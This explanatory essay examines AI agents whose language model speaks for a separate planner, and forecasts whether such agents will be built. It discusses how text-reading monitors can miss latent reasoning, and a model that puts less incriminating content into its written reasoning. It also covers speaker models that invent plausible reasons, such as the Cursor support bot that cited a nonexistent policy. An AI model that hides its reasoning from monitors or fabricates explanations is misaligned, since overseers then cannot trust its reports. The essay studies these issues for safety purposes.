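# Language models as the communication layer of a more general AI agent, and what this means for safety

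## What it means for a language model to speak for an agent

An AI agent that works among people has to choose what to do and tell people about it. One program can do both jobs, or developers can divide them so that one component picks the plan and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, puts the outcome into words. In the divided design, the language model is the agent's communication layer. People interact only with the language model, so they may easily mistake its words for the reasoning of the whole system.

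### The parts of an agent

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a piece of text to a probability distribution over possible replies. The program draws one reply from that distribution, so the same question can get different answers. The definition doesn't require the reply to be true. The model's only information about the case at hand is in the input text, and everything else it draws on comes from patterns it learned in training.

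*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and affects its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or handing tasks to other agents. It also distinguishes an AI model, the engine, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. Here, a general agent means one that could do most cognitive work as well as a person.

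A module is a component with its own job, inputs and outputs, such as a language model, a route-finding program or a database search. Liu and colleagues draw an agent as a diagram of modules, with arrows showing what each one passes on. One planner they describe consists of six language models: one breaks the task into parts, one proposes actions, one checks for errors, one predicts results, one evaluates them, and one coordinates the rest. An agent like this, in which a language model does the planning largely in text, is a language agent.

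Many current models write out intermediate text before they answer. This is written reasoning, or chain of thought, and people can read it. The computation behind each written word, however, takes place in long lists of numbers inside the model, its hidden states. When a model works through several steps in those numbers without writing them down, researchers speak of latent reasoning. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a sense of the difference in capacity: a written token, roughly a short word or a piece of one, carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 40,960, some 2,700 times as much. (That is room, not proof that a model fills it.)

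The line between the two is not sharp. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that even when models write out their reasoning, the hidden states often hold a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) know of no confirmed case of a leading model whose architecture is built for latent reasoning, but they note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete far more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could. Press reports attribute this to a "looped" design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.

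A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects an agent's text, internal states or actions for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, monitors check the full record of what the model does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and a parallel system covers outside customers' use whenever the model operates tools. A monitor that reads only text can miss problems the text doesn't reveal, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning.

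### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, a decision module chooses the agent's plans and actions, and a separate speaker model generates what the agent says. The decision module sends the speaker model an interface message, which can be a sentence, a structured plan or a list of numbers. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, used a planning engine as its decision module and a language model as its speaker model.

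The design is older than today's language models. Programs that generated text from data in the 1980s and 1990s worked in stages. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) describes the classical order, in which early stages decide what information to communicate and how to group it, and later ones choose words and build sentences. *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, a survey from 1994, found that none of the systems it examined had feedback from later modules to earlier ones, so a wording stage that lacked a fact could not retrieve it from an earlier stage. These systems relied on the assumption that separate components can choose the content and word it, which can be called the modular assumption. It held well enough for texts such as weather bulletins, but it is much less clear whether it holds for an agent of general ability.

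In the second arrangement, one language model both plans and talks. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) formalizes this arrangement. At each step, the same model can write a thought, call a tool such as a search engine, update a record of what it believes the user wants, or say something to the user. Only the tool calls and speech leave the agent, but the same model produces all four kinds of output, drawing on one body of text.

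In the third arrangement, a language model plans and other modules act. A household robot may use a language model to turn "clear the table" into a list of steps, and separate control modules to move the arm. Liu and colleagues describe a software equivalent, in which a language model writes code and an interpreter runs it. Here the component that talks to people may well be the one that chose the plan, though it does not control every detail of how the plan is carried out.

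Real systems mix these. A decision module may itself be a language model, as in the sleep coach that Christakopoulou and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. It has a "Talker" that chats with the user and a "Reasoner" that plans, looks things up and keeps notes on the user's goals and habits in a shared memory. Both run on the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. To keep the conversation quick, the Talker normally reads the latest notes without waiting for new ones. In one sample conversation, a user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom while the notes still placed the coaching in its opening phase. The Talker immediately produced its own plan, which listed blackout curtains under noise. One exchange later, the notes were up to date, and the Talker waited for the Reasoner's plan and copied it word for word. Both answers sound equally friendly and confident, so the user couldn't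 tell from their tone which one the Reasoner had planned.

Voice products now use delegation, in which a speaker model hands a task to another model and reports the result. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents a model that keeps up the conversation while GPT-5.5 does the harder work.

### A late parcel

A hypothetical delivery company illustrates the difficulty. Its agent must decide which van serves each customer, the order of each van's stops, and how to meet deadlines with the vans it has. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) lists these as the standard decisions of a routing system. The decision module searches for a schedule by generating a great many candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best.

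Suppose the agent looks for the delivery schedule with the lowest score, which is the minutes of driving plus a penalty for lateness. The penalty is 10 points a day for an ordinary customer and 60 points a day for a customer with a service contract. Delivering everything on time takes 410 minutes. Parcel 14 is going to an ordinary customer in an outlying village. If it waits two days for another van to pass that way, the driving falls to 350 minutes and the penalty adds 20 points, for a score of 370. No other schedule scores lower, so the agent adopts this one and sends the speaker model the interface message "parcel 14, two days late".

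The speaker model writes to the customer, apologizes and gives the new date. The message is accurate. The customer writes back and asks why the date changed.

The agent delayed the delivery because driving to the village would take an hour and delaying this customer carries only a small penalty. If the customer had a service contract, the same delay would have carried a penalty of 120 points, bringing the schedule's total to 470, and the agent would have delivered on time. The five-word message to the speaker model includes none of this. Using those words and what it learned in training about why parcels run late, the speaker model can write an excellent reply about unusually high volumes in the area, but the reply would be just as good if the actual cause were a broken-down van.

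A report is faithful if it matches both what the agent will do and the reasons that produced the choice. The first letter to the customer was faithful in what it covered. The second describes the action correctly but gives the wrong reason. "Lying" seems a poor word for this, since the component that wrote the sentence never had the true reason and so could not conceal it. The speaker model could truthfully have answered that it did not know, and a developer can train or instruct a model to do that. The arrangement does not force the model to invent a reason, but a fluent model can easily invent one when it lacks the true one.

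Something similar happened to customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, in April 2025. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who were logged out when they switched devices wrote to customer support, and that "Sam", an AI-powered bot, told them this was expected behavior under a new login policy. No such policy existed, and the company was investigating a bug. As far as outsiders could tell, the bot had no connection to the software that logged people out.

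People may also like such explanations, which makes them harder to detect. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, recorded people thinking aloud while they played the video game Frogger, then trained a translation network on the recordings to turn a game-playing agent's internal states and actions into similar sentences. People found the results more satisfying than other kinds of explanation. The researchers openly described them as explaining the behavior "as if a human had performed" it. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), states that these rationales "don't literally expose the inner workings" of the system. A listener's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a report is faithful.

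### Giving the speaker the reason

The obvious fix is a fuller interface message. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a system much like the delivery company's. A solver, a program that finds the best schedule under a set of rules, draws up degree plans for students, and a language model, GPT-4o, explains them.

They first gave GPT-4o the finished plan and all the problem data, and asked why the subject Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. GPT-4o answered that moving it there would upset the prerequisites of other subjects. This was false, because a plan with the subject in semester 3 was exactly as good, and the reason the question assumed did not exist. The researchers attributed the error to language models' tendency to accept whatever a question takes for granted. GPT-4o is an old model, and a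 current one might well work out the right answer from the same data, but it would be solving the scheduling problem again rather than reporting what the solver found.

The method turns the question "Why not semester 4?" into an extra rule, that the subject must be in semester 4, and sends it back to the solver, which looks for a plan that obeys this rule and is at least as good as the original. If there is none, the method extracts a minimal set of conflicting rules, meaning that dropping any one of them removes the conflict. For semester 4, the set included a compulsory later subject that runs only in autumn and its spring-only prerequisites. A program then writes each rule as a plain sentence, links the rules that involve the same choices, and gives the resulting graph to the language model.

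The researchers compared this graph with a bare list of the same reasons, on 65 questions about degree plans and 65 about project schedules. GPT-4o's explanations included on average 84% and 85% of the reasons, respectively, when it was given the graph, and 64% and 69% when it was given the list. The list worked fine when there were fewer than five reasons. So the form of an interface message matters as well as its content, and even with the graph, the explanations omitted about 15% of the reasons.

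A set of clashing rules is a true fact about the problem, but it doesn't record how the solver searched. The same question can also have several such sets, and the solver returns only one. This is probably enough for the customer with the late parcel. A message such as "parcel 14, two days late; on-time delivery would cost 40 points more; ordinary customer rate" would let the speaker model give a faithful answer, even if the company would rather not send it.

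Using one language model for everything would not guarantee that the stated reason is the real one either. If the model that wrote the schedule also answers the customer, it may be able to find the reason in its earlier written reasoning. But Davies and Bearman list among the known failures of written reasoning a case in which the model has already fixed its answer and then writes a plausible justification for it. A gap like the one between decision module and speaker model can therefore exist inside a single model, where there is no interface message to inspect.

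Will developers build general agents this way, with one component planning and a language model speaking for it, or will the language model do the planning too? If they do divide the work, how much would people learn about the agent from what it tells them? The delivery company's customer learned the date but nothing about the penalty rates. A general agent would make far larger choices than when to deliver a parcel, and the people relying on its account of those choices would include those responsible for stopping it.

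## Arguments about whether general agents will be built this way

A general agent will speak through a separate language model only if something other than that model does the planning and developers find that attaching a language model is the easiest way to let the planner communicate. Most published forecasts cover only the first condition. They don't settle the second, since a planner with general ability might learn to talk without a separate model.

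### Reasons to expect a separate planner

Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, argues that a system has to predict what each action would lead to in order to choose well among them. He calls the component that makes these predictions a world model. It computes the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A planner can then try out sequences of actions in its world model and keep one whose result meets the goal, much as the delivery company's decision module tries out schedules. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions, and that a good world model has to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, which language-model developers tend to ignore. He concludes that language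 models are essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative.

In a 2024 interview with Shaastra, *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun also argues that a language model performs a fixed number of steps for each output, whereas reasoning is a search that takes longer on harder problems. He holds that language is only one medium of thought, and has compared language models to Broca's area, a small region of the brain associated with producing speech. If he is right, a language model would be a modest part of a general agent, and other parts would do the planning.

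The premise about fixed computation fails for a model that writes out its reasoning. Each token may take a fixed amount of computation, but the model can write more tokens on a harder problem and build on what it has written. Programmers can also use the model as part of a search. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes how a system called Tree of Thoughts did this for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 using basic arithmetic. A language model proposes possible first operations, an evaluation step drops those that can no longer lead to 24, and the search continues from the rest. When it could explore five candidates at a time, the system solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone.

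LeCun's premise that agents need to predict the consequences of their actions is stronger. A software agent can often get by without predicting much, because it can run its code, read the error message and try again. An agent that mixes chemicals or moves money can't undo its actions, so it needs to predict the results first. But the language model itself might be able to make those predictions, because training on enough text and images may have taught it many of the consequences of actions. LeCun's argument holds only if the model has learned too few of them to guide the agent.

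Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, starts from the human brain instead. He argues that people start companies and invent sciences without a more intelligent being assigning them tasks, so some algorithm can do this, and it must be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) locates most of this algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one learning procedure running in some 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how this procedure works. One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes answers that people were also slow to put wheels on suitcases. He expects AI of this kind in roughly 5 to 25 years.

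In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes classifies the future system as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a score called the reward. "Model-based" means that the program also learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. "Actor-critic" means that one part proposes actions while another estimates how much reward they will bring. Of the existing systems he names, the closest is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games.

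Byrnes argues that a language model couldn't become the kind of planner he has in mind because its abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. He illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult proof. A model with random settings would produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. That rises to 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, imitation supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95%. But this count overstates the importance of imitation, because the step from 0.1% to 30% makes the model useful. Byrnes acknowledges that the balance may shift as developers do more reinforcement learning. A language model that got most of its ability from reward on long tasks would already be much closer to his planner.

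His more specific argument is about learning on the job. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a language model trained only on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks as input, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen while it reads. To write each token, it passes the whole text through a limited number of layers, and in that one pass it has to work out what a matrix is, then matrix multiplication, then the ideas that rest on those. In Byrnes's view, writing notes to itself doesn't help, because on the next pass the notes are more unfamiliar text. A student's brain, by contrast, would change over several weeks with the same books until the sentences made sense. He predicts the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books, though nobody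 had run the experiment when he wrote this.

One good objection in the replies to the essay is that writing a token feeds the result of the last layer back into the first, so a model might learn to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly, and reinforcement learning could reward it for doing so. The same commenter doubts that automating AI research would need many concepts as new as linear algebra would be to that model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that a long input plus stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) points to research on updating the weights themselves. Byrnes doesn't accept the current methods as real continual learning. But a language model would still do the planning under all these fixes, so he could be right about the defect and still wrong that fixing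 it requires a different kind of AI.

The agents that safety researchers have long worried about would plan privately toward their goals, as people can. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that language models showed no sign of this, so they belonged to a different class of system, and their limits and good behavior were little evidence about later agents. On this view, developers who wanted general ability would have to change or abandon the design, and the old concerns would then apply. Commenters pointed out that agents built from language models might become very capable while doing all their serious planning in written text. One put the chance of reaching AI that could automate research in this way at around 15%, and another thought it much higher.

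Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) is easier to check because it makes predictions. It predicts that reinforcement learning will not extend language models' abilities far beyond fields where answers are easy to verify, that the models will not become agents of broad scope, and that reports of AI models innovating on their own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis added that if mathematics were solved, the other predictions might no longer hold.

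### Borrowing a voice

The reason to expect a planner to communicate through a language model is mainly economic. Training a leading language model takes hundreds of engineers and a huge computing bill, while one developer can connect a finished model to another program with a short script. A planner trained on video, sensor readings or rewards would probably not come with good English, and customers like products they can talk to. Its makers would therefore use an existing language model instead of training their own. Buckner comes closest to this argument when he notes that networks with human-level language output are now readily available, and that Google's Inner Monologue robot used an off-the-shelf language model. Companies already sell voice products that delegate work to other systems.

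These premises seem sound, but they lead to a two-part agent only if the planner can't talk well by itself and the language model can't plan well enough to replace the planner. Byrnes's planner probably doesn't meet the first condition. *Foom & Doom 1* claims that a powerful future AI won't need anyone to invent robotics algorithms for it, because it will learn to run a robot as a person learns to operate one by remote control. By the same reasoning, it would learn to speak. Early versions might then use a borrowed language model that later versions don't include.

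The script that passes a planner's output to the language model is easy to write only if the message is simple, such as "parcel 14, two days late". Lera-Leri and colleagues needed a special procedure to extract a solver's reasons and arrange them so that GPT-4o could use most of them. Their solver worked from explicit rules, and a planner that has learned everything from experience may have no such rules to extract.

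### The language model as the agent

The main rival forecast is that the language model will do the planning itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, compare the language model in such an agent to its cerebral cortex. Files of ordinary sentences serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The agent summarizes what it observes, stores the summary, and calls the model to form a plan from the stored sentences. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents ran on GPT-3.5. One resident, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election. He spent a day canvassing, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

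They give two reasons to think such agents could become fully general. First, many people regard language models that also handle images as a promising route to general AI. A language agent is such a model with memory and tools added, so if the model can become general, the agent can too. Second, they define a general agent as one that can form and pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals, which language agents can already begin to do. To become fully general, language agents would need better means of acting, more memory and stronger reasoning, and nothing in principle prevents these improvements.

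The argument shows that the design is possible, but not that developers will choose it. The argument's first reason assumes what LeCun and Byrnes deny. To predict that developers will choose the design, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini appeal to its capability, its ease of use, a general preference for understandable systems, and their belief that it is safer. They also concede that language agents may do poorly where success depends on know-how or experiment. They suggest that developers could then add reinforcement-learning modules for narrow jobs, which would leave the language model in charge and give other components the skilled work.

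Language models' performance since then matters more than what is possible in principle. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, in February 2026, Liron put the latest figure at around fourteen hours, but noted that METR's test was running short of hard tasks. By December, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Byrnes admitted in the interview that he would have guessed a lower figure than Liron's. He also withdrew his earlier word "plateau", since chess programs keep improving at chess too. But he still expects language models to struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data.

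Progress in mathematics was even faster. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI doing high-quality mathematical research on its own. In April 2026 Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that models were good at finding the easily solved problems in long lists, but that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures. By August, Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, credited language models with solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars each.

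On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow (Freiberger 2026, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*). It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one had been solved before. The proof shows that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reported that many experts had thought of the problem as having no outside force. It also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster wanted the key ideas credited to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. In November, as Tao reported, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

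Ruthenis's prediction about innovations has failed, because a computer-checked proof of a Millennium problem is neither hype nor a selection effect. The prediction about easily verified fields has held up much better, because these results come from mathematics and software, where a program can easily check an answer. They are therefore weaker evidence about an agent that has to run a hospital or a negotiation.

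Byrnes can also still defend a narrower version of his position. If the key ideas for the Navier–Stokes result came from earlier human work, the result fits his view that language models are good at using existing concepts and weak at inventing new ones. Collas similarly distinguishes proofs, which machines now produce, from the understanding that mathematicians work for. But most human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas, and if language models can produce proofs of this kind despite being weak at inventing concepts, that weakness would not stop them from planning most of what people want agents to do.

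LeCun's claim that language models cannot carry out a long search for an answer no longer holds. Neither does his claim that an agent needs a separately trained world model before it can plan usefully, at least for work done on a computer. His argument may still hold for the physical world and for actions that can't be undone, since results on proofs and programs are weak evidence about either. He may also be right that thought doesn't have to take place in language, but this doesn't clearly distinguish the two designs, because language models can also do latent reasoning.

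Engineers who doubt the two-part design often appeal to the "bitter lesson". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, used this name in 2019 for his observation that general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around people's ideas of how a task divides up. Splitting an agent into a decider and a talker is one such idea, so on this view a single network trained on everything should overtake it. Single trained networks have already overtaken the staged text generators of the 1980s and 1990s. Buckner gives a smaller example from computer vision, where designers once joined one kind of network for recognizing features to another for arranging them. Many now prefer to use a single transformer, the design behind language models, for both.

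The lesson is a generalization from past cases, and it doesn't clearly favor language models. A planner that learns from its own experience fits the lesson at least as well, because it relies less on human ideas than language models, which learned mostly from human writing. Developers also need a reason to switch. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) observes that new approaches to AI proved useful when the old one had stopped improving with more computing power, which hasn't happened with language models. The same essay points out that a leading lab could now scale up a new approach very quickly. That weakens any forecast based on how well established language models are.

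### Designs in between

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes "role architectures". Different AI systems would propose plans, evaluate them, carry them out and revise them as results come in, while people choose among the plans with AI help. One general model can fill all the AI roles, often with only a different prompt for each, which makes specialization easy. Drexler argues that the bitter lesson is about how to train models and is not a reason to avoid giving a trained model a specialized job.

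If Drexler is right, general agents will have separate components for deciding and speaking, but the components may be copies of the same model. The speaker would then understand anything the planner could put into text. It might not see everything, because Drexler would let the models that develop a proposal exchange messages people can't read, provided the final plan consists of concrete actions and comes with an explanation that stands up to scrutiny. The six-part planner that Liu and colleagues describe already resembles this design. The forecast is weakest on why developers would choose to build agents this way. Drexler mostly argues that the design is practical and prudent, but some developers will prefer one agent that runs by itself, especially if it is faster.

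Psychologists in the tradition of Lev Vygotsky hold that children first talk themselves through tasks aloud and later do so silently, and that this inner speech helps them plan and pay attention. Buckner suggests that a language model could do the same for an agent with separate modules for perception, memory and movement. In the Inner Monologue robot, one module describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action worked, and the language model reads both and writes the next step. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the robot a hint about its weight, the model wrote a new goal, to find a lighter block.

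The words in that robot direct its actions, so it is closer to a language agent than to a planner that uses a language model only to talk to people. This difference matters to anyone monitoring the words, because a sentence that sets the next goal is part of the decision, while one written for a customer may be unrelated to it. A more brain-like version, in which the other modules made most of the decisions and the inner speech only slightly influenced them, would be harder to classify.

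### What would tell the forecasts apart

Byrnes himself proposed the clearest test of his case for a new kind of AI. Someone could train a language model on data that excludes linear algebra, then give it textbooks on the subject and see whether it can answer hard questions they don't cover. If it can, his case would lose much of its support. Failure would support his case, but less strongly if a language model that updates its weights then passed. His other test is whether an AI can found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. A language-model agent that did this would refute his forecast.

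The strongest evidence for LeCun's view would be a robot that plans with a learned world model and handles a broad range of unfamiliar jobs clearly better than robots that plan with language models and have similar data and computing power. Better grasping alone would fit Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hybrid just as well. Ruthenis's remaining prediction is best tested on work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction or negotiating a contract. If models trained mainly on code and mathematics became as good at that work as they are at proofs, the language-agent forecast would be hard to dispute.

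A successful new planner would leave open whether general agents will use a separate language model to communicate in the long run. If the reuse argument is right, the planner's first commercial version will communicate through an existing language model. What its developers do after that would be more informative. They might keep the two components separate for years, because each is easier to replace or improve alone. Or they might train both together until the messages between them stop resembling text, or find that the planner has begun to write better than the language model.

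## What brain research says about separating language from thought

People who expect an agent to have separate parts for deciding and speaking often point to the human brain, as LeCun does when he compares language models to Broca's area. In most adults, a group of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, called the language network, handles words and grammar in listening, reading, speaking and writing. If people can reason without this network, then at least one kind of general intelligence has separate systems for thinking and for putting thoughts into words.

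### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men who had severe aphasia after large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men couldn't reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". When they matched spoken sentences like these to one of two pictures, they scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

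Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. On 40 subtractions that included such reversed pairs, the men got 40, 35 and 37 right. They also understood brackets. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. On 64 problems with brackets, each man got between 12 and 21 answers wrong, but they made this mistake only four times, once and twice, respectively.

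The men still had some language. Each could match about nine in ten spoken words to the right picture, so the study is better evidence that people can calculate without grammar than that they can calculate without words. But two of the men also had trouble with number words and could still calculate in digits, so they probably weren't silently naming the numbers as they calculated.

*Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to logic with two men, S.A. and G.S. S.A., now 78, appears to be one of the three from 2005. The men saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of visual pattern puzzles, they solved 25 and 26 out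 of 30, roughly two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

Two patients is a small number, but people with milder aphasia would be less informative, because they might be reasoning with the language they had left. The tests are a more serious limitation. The usual tests of pure deduction are written in sentences, which these men couldn't follow, and the pattern puzzles mix deduction with guessing a rule from examples.

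A few people with severe aphasia can still do logic, but most do worse. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) notes that earlier case series consistently linked global aphasia, the most severe form, with the worst problems with numbers. Kean and colleagues reply that the areas for language and calculation lie close together, so a stroke often damages both. Their explanation seems right. If language were necessary for logic, nobody who had lost it could do logic, so a few clear exceptions count for more than many patients who lost both. But the exceptions don't show how much healthy people use language when they reason.

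### Scans of healthy people

Functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, gives some evidence on whether language is separate from thought. Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, 17 to 23 of whom did each logic task. They first located each person's language network by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of nonsense words, then measured activity in the same areas during reasoning.

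The signal rose by 1.55 percentage points more for sentences than for nonsense words. It rose by only 0.26 points more when people worked out a list rule than when they applied one they knew, a small but statistically significant difference. Hard visual patterns produced no significant increase over easy ones, and neither did hard syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So the block is not large." Finding rules and solving patterns instead engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas active in many difficult tasks. The harder syllogisms engaged still other areas.

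The language areas responded about as strongly to the syllogisms as to ordinary sentences, because people had to read the problem. But their response didn't depend on how hard the deduction was, which suggests that they processed the meaning of the sentences while other areas carried out the deduction.

Earlier scans gave similar results for other tasks. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* summarizes a 2011 study in which only one of the language regions responded to arithmetic, working memory or tests of mental control. Broca's area had long been a source of confusion because some studies linked it to language and others to effort in general. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) examined people's brains individually and found both kinds of region there. LeCun's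 comparison to Broca's area is therefore somewhat misleading, and the language network as a whole would be a better comparison.

Some neuroscientists think this research relies too heavily on fMRI. The method is slow to register changes in brain activity, and Kean and colleagues accept that it could miss a brief use of language, which electrodes inside the brain might detect.

### What language is for

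In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) use such findings to argue that no kind of thought tested so far requires language. They also argue that good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning, since many people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

Other evidence comes from languages themselves, which seem to have developed to suit speakers and listeners. Common words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to stand close together. For "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between directly related words add up to 13 in English. They would add up to 22 in a language that put verbs after their objects but kept prepositions before nouns, a combination that rarely occurs. Ambiguity also makes sense in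 conversation, because listeners can use what they already know to work out the meaning, but it would be odd in a system used only for thinking. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because people could still think in a medium that developed for talking.

Watumull's rejoinder, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. *Why language really is not a communication system* proposes that language evolved for other purposes and people later adapted it for communication. That could be true without affecting the evidence from modern adults, and Fedorenko and colleagues make no strong claim about how language originated. Watumull's view is harder to reconcile with the two men who solved logic problems despite severe aphasia, unless the language that creates thoughts is more abstract than the words and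 grammar they had lost.

A more modest reply is that language helps people think even though they can think without it. The evidence from the patients refutes the view that thought requires language, but *Language may indeed influence thought* observes that few psychologists now hold that view. Fedorenko and colleagues accept much of the modest reply. They cite studies in which children solved problems about relations more easily after learning to call a large object "daddy" and a small one "baby". Deaf children who grow up with little access to any language can still learn mathematics and complex reasoning, but some of their reasoning develops late.

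Other evidence that language plays a role in thought comes from experiments in which a verbal task, such as repeating syllables, disrupts a nonverbal one. Kean and colleagues respond that many of these experiments didn't compare the verbal task with an equally hard nonverbal distraction. They also suggest that words may help as digits or diagrams do, by letting people record intermediate results.

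The patients all learned to reason before they lost their language, and Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn arithmetic. The brain evidence is therefore compatible with an agent that learns most of what it knows from text and then plans without words.

### Good grammar and good reasons

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) applies the same division to AI. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, including grammar, word forms and word meanings. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A letter about parcel 14 can have perfect grammar and wording and still give the wrong reason for the delay.

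In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues judged language models surprisingly good at formal competence and patchy at functional competence, and suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for the two. Models have since proved long-open conjectures, so the functional weakness is much less evident. The distinction still helps show what a speaker model needs. Formal competence alone would let it write a grammatical sentence, but to answer a customer's question it also has to understand the interface message and what the customer wants to know. A model that can do this can also come up with a plausible reason that isn't in the message.

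### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

People also sometimes explain their actions without knowing the real cause. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain. Afterward, the left half, which usually controls speech, mostly receives what the patient sees on the right, and the right half what the patient sees on the left. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed such a patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. He probably chose it because of the snow, which the speaking half of his brain hadn't seen.

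The speaking half of P.S.'s brain is a closer parallel to the speaker model than the language network is. That half could reason and knew a good deal about chickens and shovels, and it gave a sensible explanation from the information it had, much as the delivery company's speaker model might give high volumes in the area as a reason.

Researchers have studied only a few of these patients closely, and they disagree about how divided the patients are. In 2017, Yaïr Pinto and colleagues described two who could report where an object had appeared anywhere in view, by speaking or by pointing with either hand, but who couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. This may be because some information still crosses between the halves of the brain by other routes, or because one half picks up cues from what the other makes the body do. These findings make it less certain what the speaking half of P.S.'s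 brain knew, though they don't cast doubt on what he said.

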